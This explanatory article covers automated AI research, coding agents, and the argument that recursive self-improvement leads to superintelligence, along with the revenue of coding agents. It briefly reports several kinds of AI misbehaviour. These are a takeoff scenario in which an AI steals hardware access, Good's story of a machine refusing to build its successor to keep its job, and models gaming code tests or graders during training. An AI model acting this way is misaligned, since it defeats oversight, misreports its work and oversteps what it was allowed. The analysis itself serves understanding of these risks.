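# Coding, automated AI research and the argument that AI can bootstrap itself to superintelligence

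## How AI models are built, and which parts of the work AI could do

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The work includes writing the code that trains them, running experiments, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The companies behind the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already give a good part of this work to coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help. The companies have a commercial reason to develop these agents because customers pay for them. Many people in the field also expect that using models to help build better models could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work.

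That expectation, the bootstrap argument, combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. AI can speed up AI research without the speed-up growing from one model to the next, and even a growing speed-up could end well short of superintelligence. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of how AI research is done, which involves much more than programming.

### From an idea to a new model

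A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pre-training sets these numbers by making the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text and code. Post-training then turns the network into a useful assistant or agent, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as an effort to get one more improvement into a core training run.

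Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more per token if near-identical web pages were removed from its training data. The researcher writes a filter to remove the duplicates, then trains two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the original. If the first scores better, someone has to check whether the improvement comes from the filter or from chance or a bug. The team then repeats the test on a larger scale, because an effect in a small model may shrink or vanish in a big one. If the improvement persists, the team uses the filter in the main training run, along with many other changes, and evaluates the finished model. A failure at any of these steps can delay all the others.

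Unlike the earlier tests, the main run is too expensive for almost anyone to repeat. *No Second Run* (2026), from the research groups SII and Xinxu AI, documents one such run in unusual detail. The model has 30 billion parameters, which is small compared with the largest companies' models, but it still took hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time. Before training it, the team built six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages. It then made two pilot runs, stopping the first after 1 trillion tokens and the second after 3 trillion, and trained the final model on 11.8 trillion. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score over 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The team changed data and training settings together, so nobody can tell how much any single change contributed.

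One fault shows why the work is hard to divide neatly into parts. The network sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and training includes a penalty to spread the load evenly among them. In the second pilot, agents scanning the training metrics noticed that two layers were badly unbalanced while the overall average looked normal. A load-balance fault of this kind came from a change in the infrastructure code interacting with the settings of the training algorithm, and no single team had all the evidence. The developers used the pilots to find problems like this one, not to extrapolate final scores. They argue that small differences at pilot scale can grow large over trillions of tokens.

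### Six phases of research work

A list of tasks is more useful than a job title for tracking how much of this work AI can do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists over sixty tasks in six phases. O\*NET is the standard database that economists use to break American occupations into tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is far too coarse for this purpose. The first task in that entry, for example, is to analyse problems involving hardware and software. Epoch AI decided against sorting its own list by stage of training because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear under every stage.

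Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the same work more coarsely, into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. The table applies that distinction to the six phases. The fit is approximate, since designing an experiment takes both.

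| Phase | What it covers | In the duplicate-page example | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether duplicates are worth the effort at all | Research |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | What counts as a duplicate, and what to compare | Both |
| Build | Code and datasets | The filter and the filtered data | Engineering |
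| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, service to users | The small and large training runs | Engineering |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Whether the gain is real | Research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The case for using the filter in the main run | Both |

Each phase breaks down into smaller tasks. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Monitoring includes catching problems early and restoring the run. Benchmarks that test only short programs don't cover such tasks. This is one reason Epoch AI wanted the list, since people can use it to see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. Epoch AI acknowledges that the list is limited because it describes how humans do AI research, and future systems might make progress quite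 differently.

The phases also take very unequal amounts of time. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), eight researchers described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. They spent little time forming hypotheses and most of it on implementation, but considered both crucial. They also expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. If they are right, AI could do the work that takes up most of a research project's time while humans still set its direction.

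### Labour, compute and data

Building a better model takes labour, compute and data. Labour is the time of researchers and engineers, and now of the AI agents that work for them. Compute is the computing power of specialised chips, which companies must divide between training the next model, testing research ideas, and running existing models for customers and their own staff. Data takes both labour and compute to prepare.

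Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and a single gain of this sort is a compute multiplier. Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better methods

If a company trains its next model with 4 times as much compute as the last one, using methods that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. The new model should perform about as well as one trained by the old methods on 12 times the last model's compute. The factor of 3 may itself be a product, such as 1.5 from a data filter times 2 from a better training algorithm. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic emphasizes that its compute multipliers "stack" in this way and says it expects its model Claude eventually to discover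 new ones by itself.

Two improvements may overlap and together yield less than the product of their separate gains, and a multiplier measured on small models may not hold for large ones. Having 12 times the effective compute also doesn't make a model 12 times as capable. Epoch AI regards such inputs as only rough proxies for what a model can do.

Effective compute does help show where AI could contribute. Agents can supply labour, and that labour can produce algorithmic progress. They can also produce some of the data. In the run that *No Second Run* documents, agents worked through 220,000 proposed changes to software projects, and the verified records of their work came to more than 100 billion tokens of training material. Agents working inside a research laboratory cannot increase its supply of chips, and they need chips themselves to run.

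### What a coding agent does in a session

Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and stops, a coding agent works in a loop. It consists of a similar model inside a harness, a program that connects the model to files, a command line and other tools. After the user states a task, the model requests certain files, and the harness returns their contents as text. The model then writes a change or a command. The harness carries it out and returns the output, often an error message, which the model uses to produce its next step. This continues until the tests pass, the model reports that it has finished, or the user steps in.

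In one case at Anthropic, a routine software upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a goal, a little text about the incident and access to the cluster, and Claude worked out the method itself. It went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The session took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

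The power of such a session comes largely from the feedback. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, isolated this effect in a small experiment with logical programs, using an explicit search procedure instead of a language model. For programs with eight inputs, a blind search needed 1,094 checks on average to find the correct repair. A search that remembered each counterexample and skipped every candidate that conflicted with one needed about 10. Both searches could solve the same set of problems. Permission to edit more parts of the program raised the number of solvable problems from 81 to 2,187. The setting is artificial, but the experiment shows that what an agent can solve depends on what people allow it to modify as well as on how well it searches.

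### Degrees of automation

By Anthropic's own rough account, its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, when they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents edited whole files on their own, and by mid-2026 they were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. Epoch AI's rating scale describes similar steps for a single task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, through 3, where it does large chunks under close direction, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Each task gets its own rating because a model can lead on one and only assist on another.

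OpenAI describes two stages in automating the researcher's whole job. The first is an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this stage. The second is an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 and says would also work under human supervision.

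A group of 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a more general ladder that same month in a paper with the title *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises its five levels:

- Level 1: AI carries out upgrades that humans have designed.
- Level 2: AI diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
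- Level 3: AI also decides what the model learns next.
- Level 4: AI also decides how the model adapts after release.
- Level 5: AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on the ladder, with 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. The levels are based on who controls the process of improvement, and reveal little about how much research the AI does or how good it is. A small experimental program that rewrites its own method of improvement could qualify for Level 5, while a large group of agents that writes nearly all of a company's code to human designs would be at Level 1. Even at Level 5, humans may still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto a release. The researchers describe sustained gains across successive generations of models as still an open problem.

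### Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a stricter definition, in which the improvement must increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can involve a whole research organisation of agents, humans, automatic tests and computers, rather than just a program rewriting its own code, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

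Much of the technical literature uses a less demanding definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts any process as RSI if an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and uses the revised system from then on. An agent that saves notes on its mistakes and consults them later could meet that definition. *No Second Run* applies the term to a loop of proposing, running, measuring and updating that improves the whole training project, including its staff.

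When companies write about RSI, they usually mean the far end of the scale, though they do not always say so. Anthropic defines RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached that point. OpenAI writes about measuring its progress toward RSI and reserves "full RSI" for something it does not yet know how to reach safely. For the bootstrap argument, full RSI means that the process runs without human researchers. At OpenAI in September 2026, people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Yang, an expert quoted in the German magazine Der Spiegel (2026), says a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks alone.

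A figure with "RSI" in its name can therefore mean much less than it seems to. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on an "RSI Index", against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index tests skills such as repairing research systems, speeding up chip-level code and running experiments. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject, warns against reading the score as the percentage of RSI achieved so far. The score measures how well a model can take part in AI research, but not whether the improved system is any better at making the next improvement.

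The companies' safety policies offer more concrete markers, which The Rundown AI compared in September 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold is met when AI fully automates, at roughly comparable cost, a team that works on improving AI capabilities. Anthropic's is met when AI replaces its entire research staff at competitive cost, or when automated research sharply accelerates development. OpenAI looks for fully automated AI research, and one of its indicators is a sustained run of model generations that each take a fifth of the time the equivalent work took in 2024. A company could replace its research staff with AI without speeding up development, or the reverse.

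Superintelligence is a level of ability, whereas recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process that might or might not lead to it. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the common definition of superintelligence, a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Machine learning is only one of those domains, so an AI could outdo every human researcher at designing neural networks and still fall short of the best lawyers, biologists or diplomats. RSI could also stall before reaching superintelligence if each model built a slightly better successor but the gains shrank toward zero.

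## The bootstrap argument, premise by premise

The argument that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence began as a single paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, probably with a very large artificial neural network.

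Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes everyone at everything, which keeps his argument short. Such a machine can already write code, pick research problems and argue a legal case, so he did not have to show that skill at designing machines brings other skills with it. He did need to assume that a better designer can always find a much better design, and he gave no argument for this. He did answer other objections. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a human, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He also mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He thought even that machine could gradually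 transform itself by acquiring new equipment.

### Whether each step pays for the next

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divides the argument into three steps. People will build human-level AI, that AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and this will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step carries the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war or a ban, keeps humans or AIs from using their ability to build intelligent systems. The last step depends on the missing assumption, which Chalmers makes central to the argument and calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

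Small changes to this thesis greatly alter the result. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, as in an example from Chalmers, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He finds the thesis plausible, partly because a fairly small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. That comparison is weak evidence because it covers one problem at one time, whereas the thesis has to hold while each generation uses up the easier improvements.

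Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, proposed a model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises. In it, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). An explosion needs the effort to grow faster than the difficulty, which could happen once the system supplies most of the effort itself. A commenter on the guide found Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance weak. The commenter argued that spare hardware and existing content give a boost only once, and that developers had probably used up both, so a fast rise would have to come from an enormous increase in effort.

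Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the question as one about investment. When AI puts its ability into improving AI, how much ability comes back? He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. With k below 1 the chain reaction dies out, and with k above 1 it grows. The equivalent for AI gives three scenarios:

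- **Fizzle.** Each steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so the returns soon dwindle to almost nothing.
- **Combustion.** AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially. Growth speeds up gradually.
- **Explosion.** AI improves far faster than any human institution, because it can reinvest its discoveries in larger, faster or better-designed minds. Humans have never been able to do that with their own brains.

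Yudkowsky favours the last of these. As evidence, he points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

He attributes the combustion view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed whether one small project could pull away from the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its own tools to improve its tools, and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and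 video conferencing, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that whether a competitor pulls ahead depends largely on how quickly its output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and the mouse did not make Engelbart's engineers any cleverer.

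### A company of copies

A large AI company might now supply much of that community itself, without any single AI agent needing to rewrite itself. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written in early 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball expects each leading company's effective workforce to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI agents.

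The engineer Eric Drexler makes this the main point of *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. He argues that many specialised tools remove delays from research that people still direct, and the research then yields better tools. His example is automatic differentiation. Researchers once derived the formulas needed to train each new family of neural networks by hand, which was slow and error-prone. Once software did the algebra, many more people could enter the field.

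The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff discussed a population of AI researchers in 1985, and Yudkowsky allowed for "a global population of AIs". The larger change is that the companies start with models that are good at parts of AI research, whereas Good started with a machine better than everyone at everything. Their argument therefore has to show that AI can decide what to research and that skill at AI research extends to other work, both of which were true of Good's machine by definition. It also includes a source of growth that Good did not consider, since a company with enough chips can add researchers by running more copies of a model, without waiting for a smarter one.

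### The seven premises

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts in a survey the year before said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. "Could" is compatible with thinking it unlikely. For the automation of AI research to lead to superintelligence, each of the following has to be true:

1. Companies have strong reasons to automate AI research.
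2. AI can carry out the work, from writing code to running and analysing experiments.
3. AI can choose the work, which means deciding what to try, what to drop and what to scale up.
4. Automating the work speeds up overall progress in AI.
5. The gains compound, and no fixed input, such as chips or data, caps them.
6. The resulting ability is general and extends far beyond AI research.
7. Neither errors nor deliberate restraint stops the loop.

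If companies lacked strong reasons to automate research (premise 1), the loop might still start with government money, but probably later and on a smaller scale. If AI could not do all the work (premise 2), every task left to people would hold up progress. Drexler observes that easing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would bring a revolution.

Suppose AI can do the work but cannot choose which work to do (premise 3). Ball pictures a brilliant researcher with many automated juniors to test variations on an idea. That researcher would get far more done, but would still have to think of the ideas, win over colleagues and persuade managers to grant the computing power. Each new model would do the assigned work faster, but the human share would take as long as before, so the acceleration would level off.

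Premise 4 can fail even when AI does most of the work, because more labour may not produce proportionately more progress. Ball starts with an estimate that human researchers at one company make AI training about 4 times as efficient each year. Ten times as many researchers might raise the annual gain to a factor of 40. If the humans had already been finding most of the useful improvements, the gain might rise only to a factor of 8, or 4.8. Ball offers these numbers as illustrations and considers the factor of 40 unlikely.

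If the gains do not compound, or if a fixed supply of chips or data caps them (premise 5), AI speeds up progress but does not cause an explosion, because the rate of progress does not keep rising with each new model. A permanent doubling of speed would still fit ten years of progress into five, and progress at that rate might eventually reach superintelligence.

Without general ability (premise 6), the loop would produce a superhuman AI engineer but not a superintelligence. Chalmers anticipated this problem by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He starts with a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and considers which other abilities would improve with it. He leaves that question open, but points out that a superb programmer does not need those abilities itself if it can build systems that have them. But those systems may need data that AI researchers cannot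 produce, however clever they are. Ball gives the example of a robot that could learn to do any physical job from enough recordings of human perception, which someone would first have to collect.

A loop that meets every other condition can still stop if an unnoticed fault spoils a long series of results or if a company or government halts it (premise 7). Chalmers considered lack of will and active prevention the most likely obstacles. Yudkowsky deliberately left restraint out of his analysis, reasoning that nobody has an incentive to prevent an intelligence explosion unless one would otherwise occur, so the question of returns comes first.

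### Whether the conclusion follows

Taken literally, the seven premises do not quite entail that superintelligence will arrive. Gains can build on one another and still add up to a limited total, as in the series that never passes 21%, so premise 5 has to mean that the gains stay large enough for long enough to reach superintelligence. Intelligence might also have a ceiling. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to one, which is a good reason to expect some room above the human level, but it doesn't show how much. Premise 7 covers only errors and restraint, so a war, a financial collapse or the loss of chip supplies could still end the process.

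Rewording can close these gaps. Premise 5 could state that AI's research ability keeps rising until it is far beyond the human level, and the conclusion could add the condition that no outside event intervenes. The argument is then valid, but the new premise already contains most of the conclusion, so anyone who doubts one will doubt the other. The dispute is therefore mainly about evidence, especially on whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

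A chain of seven premises is also less certain than any one of them. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all seven are true would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 80% each, it would be about 21%. The probability of superintelligence would be higher than either figure, because it could also arrive through slower progress that people direct.

### Whether it would be sudden

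The seven premises don't specify how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence. They are compatible with all three speeds of takeoff that *Superintelligence 6* takes from Bostrom: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Even a moderate takeoff would be hard to manage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how AI that accelerates research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.

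The argument for a sudden takeoff needs further assumptions. Chalmers quotes an argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and no longer endorses, which assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs do the research, they run on the faster computers they have designed. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would end the series early. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, since machines could become much faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse.

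Delays can matter as much as returns. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same k, Yudkowsky notes, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research also has delays, including experiments, training runs and the construction of chip factories. His scenario of a sudden takeoff depends on an AI that can avoid the longest of these by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing access to existing hardware.

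Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had a different reason to expect a short transition. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size, so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. AI has developed more gradually, with companies selling models and using them in their own work well before the models could take over research. Good would have welcomed this, since he wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Drexler expects capabilities to accumulate gradually, but his point about bottlenecks still allows a late jump. A company that has automated nearly all its research must wait for people to do the remaining steps until AI takes over the last of them.

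## Why labs put coding first

The bootstrap argument starts from the premise that companies have strong reasons to automate AI research. Coding agents would do much of that research, but companies also have two other reasons to build them. Programming is unusually easy to teach a model because a computer can check whether code works, and businesses pay a lot for programming. By June 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $14 billion a year, little more than a year after its release.

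### How tests train a model

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Chatbot developers have often relied on people's ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect and sometimes wrong. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses an automatic check instead. In programming, the check is usually a set of tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer.

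Suppose a program that counts the days between two dates goes wrong in leap years. To turn this bug into a training task, developers need a copy of the program, a description of the fault, some tests that the model cannot see, and a sandbox, meaning an isolated computer where the model can run commands without affecting anything else. One training step might then go as follows:

1. The model makes eight separate attempts. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. In each one it reads files, edits the code and runs it, much as it would for a customer.
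2. The training system runs the hidden tests on all eight results. Some tests cover leap years, and others cover things the program already did correctly, so a fix that breaks something else will fail. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Two attempts pass, so the average score is 0.25. The system subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the two successes and −0.25 for the six failures.
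4. The system changes the model's parameters very slightly. The tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

In symbols:

change in parameters ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(attempt i)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score, and p(attempt i) is the probability the model gave that attempt. ∇ log p(attempt i) is the direction to move the parameters to make the attempt more likely. This is a simple form of group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

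The calculation gives every step in a successful session the same credit, whether or not it helped fix the bug, so useful habits stand out only over a great many tasks. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a huge supply of tasks that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Public code is a source of training tasks that can be checked automatically. Programmers have published an enormous number of projects with their full history, including bug reports, the changes that fixed the bugs, and the tests that came with those changes. AI developers can restore a project to its state before a fix, give the model the bug report, and use the tests to check its work. The original fix shows that the task has a solution. Pre-training data also includes much of this code, so the model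 rarely starts with no relevant skill.

A bad fix to a program also does little harm. It wastes some computing time, and then the system deletes the sandbox and starts again from exactly the same state. Legal work can't be repeated like this. A court may take a year to rule, its ruling depends on the evidence and the judge as well as on the lawyer's brief, and nobody can rerun the case with other briefs to see which would have won. A manager who reorganises a department may wait even longer for a result, and by then a new competitor or a recession may have had a larger effect than the reorganisation. Developers can ask experts or another model to grade such work, but those grades are opinions, and a model that trains on them may learn to impress the grader.

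The difference is one of degree. Software can check whether a legal brief cites real cases, but not whether its argument will persuade a judge. Code tests are also imperfect, since they cover only what someone thought to test. A model can pass them with code that no human would want to maintain, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

Programming combines automatic checks with a large market. Automatic checking alone can't explain the companies' priorities, because mathematics has it too. A proof checker can verify a formal proof at least as reliably as tests can verify a program, but few businesses buy proofs. Legal advice has many business customers but is hard to check.

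### What coding brings in

Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to an Anthropic announcement cited in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Annualised revenue, also called a run rate, usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on the rivalry between Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex, gives later figures without a source: more than $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June.

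Growth then slowed sharply. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), another copy of the same article, quotes estimates by the data firm TickerTrends of $14.3 billion on 6 July and $15.1 billion on 10 August. The article attributes the slowdown to programmers having been the easiest customers to win. They already worked at a computer with clear tasks and test results, and could tell more easily than other office workers whether the AI had finished the job. If that is right, the checkable results that make code easy to train on also make coding agents easy to sell, but only until most willing programmers have one.

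Anthropic's total revenue is better documented. In October 2026 the company filed a Form S-1, the disclosure document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, and it amended the filing in November. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, then $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, although quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). By the end of October the company's annualized run rate was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), $10 billion more than a month earlier (钛媒体, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026).

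These totals cover every use of Claude, including accounting. Claude Code accounted for a little over a fifth of Anthropic's run rate at the end of July, which 虎嗅网 puts at about $65 billion. Coding as a whole must have had a larger share, because other companies pay for direct access to the model and build coding tools on it, though some people use Claude Code for work other than programming. The available figures don't show how much of the $81 billion comes from coding.

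OpenAI's published figures for Codex are for users, not revenue. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users, about 20% of them office workers who were not developers. The head of Codex announced 20 million in August. By October the figure was above 40 million for Codex and its sister product for office work together, according to the summary of 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). The increase isn't a measure of how many more people were programming with Codex, because OpenAI had made the Codex app its new ChatGPT desktop app in July and the October count covers two products. Revenue also may not have grown in proportion to users, and 虎嗅网 notes the lack of public data on how many become high-paying business customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did say that its whole business-customer division doubled in the third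 quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February 2026, entered the market by buying Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent. By early December SpaceX had renamed Cursor Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models, according to DevOps.com. The purchase gave xAI a product that programmers already used every day, which a company cannot get just by training a better model.

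### Who pays, and how much

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. Their usage fees came to about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80% of revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In February more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and by the end of October 11,900 were paying over $100,000. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. That averages roughly $1.7 billion each.

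Usage fees depend on the number of tokens that the model reads and writes. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written for Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's 2026 models. An agent reads far more than it writes, because at each step the harness sends the model the session so far, including files and error messages. If an engineer's agents read 20 million tokens in a day and write 1 million, the bill at these prices is:

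(20 × $10) + (1 × $50) = $250

Discounts for text the model has already processed could cut this cost considerably, while running several agents in parallel could multiply it. Some customers instead pay a flat fee per person, or seat. At $200 a month, for example, a seat would cost about $10 per working day, although the seller can limit how much each person uses the model.

If an engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year, including benefits, and works 250 days, each day costs about $1,000. The $250 token bill therefore equals the cost of a quarter of the engineer's day. Companies can charge far more for a coding agent than for a chatbot that answers occasional questions, because even a large bill is small relative to the engineer's pay and is worth paying if the agent makes the engineer much more productive.

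### Whether coding is the most valuable use

People who call coding the most valuable use of AI may mean that it brings in the most revenue, makes the most profit, or does the most good for the economy. The evidence for the revenue claim is fairly good but indirect. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, about 1.7 times OpenAI's $6.7 billion. eMarketer describes Anthropic as focused on businesses and coding, and notes that it has declined to build image generators, AI browsers or shopping tools.

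The comparison shows that business customers are worth much more per user than consumers. It doesn't show that coding is worth more than all other business uses combined, because both companies sell to businesses for many purposes. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers that gave Anthropic 54% of the coding market, but a market share doesn't show how large the market is compared with other business uses. The investment firm behind the survey, Menlo Ventures, is also an investor in Anthropic.

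Office work may also catch up with coding and replace it as the largest market for agents. In June, OpenAI reported that the number of office workers using Codex was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. The office workers used it mainly to produce documents such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts, and increasingly for research and data analysis. An agent can often do such work by writing a short program, so coding is becoming harder to separate from other office work. Anthropic has extended its coding agent into an office product called Cowork, and OpenAI has merged Codex with ChatGPT.

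Profit is harder to assess, because the published figures are for whole companies and don't show whether a dollar of coding revenue is more profitable than a dollar from accounting or customer service. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, so the sales themselves look very profitable. But it also spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, and it made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, when it bought expensive computing power at short notice and recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Competition is already affecting prices, and price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took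 about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters.

The economic benefit is what the work is worth to customers and everyone else, minus what it costs to produce. Revenue can be a poor guide to it. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter may benefit a lot while adding nothing to the company's revenue, and some paid use does harm. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies.

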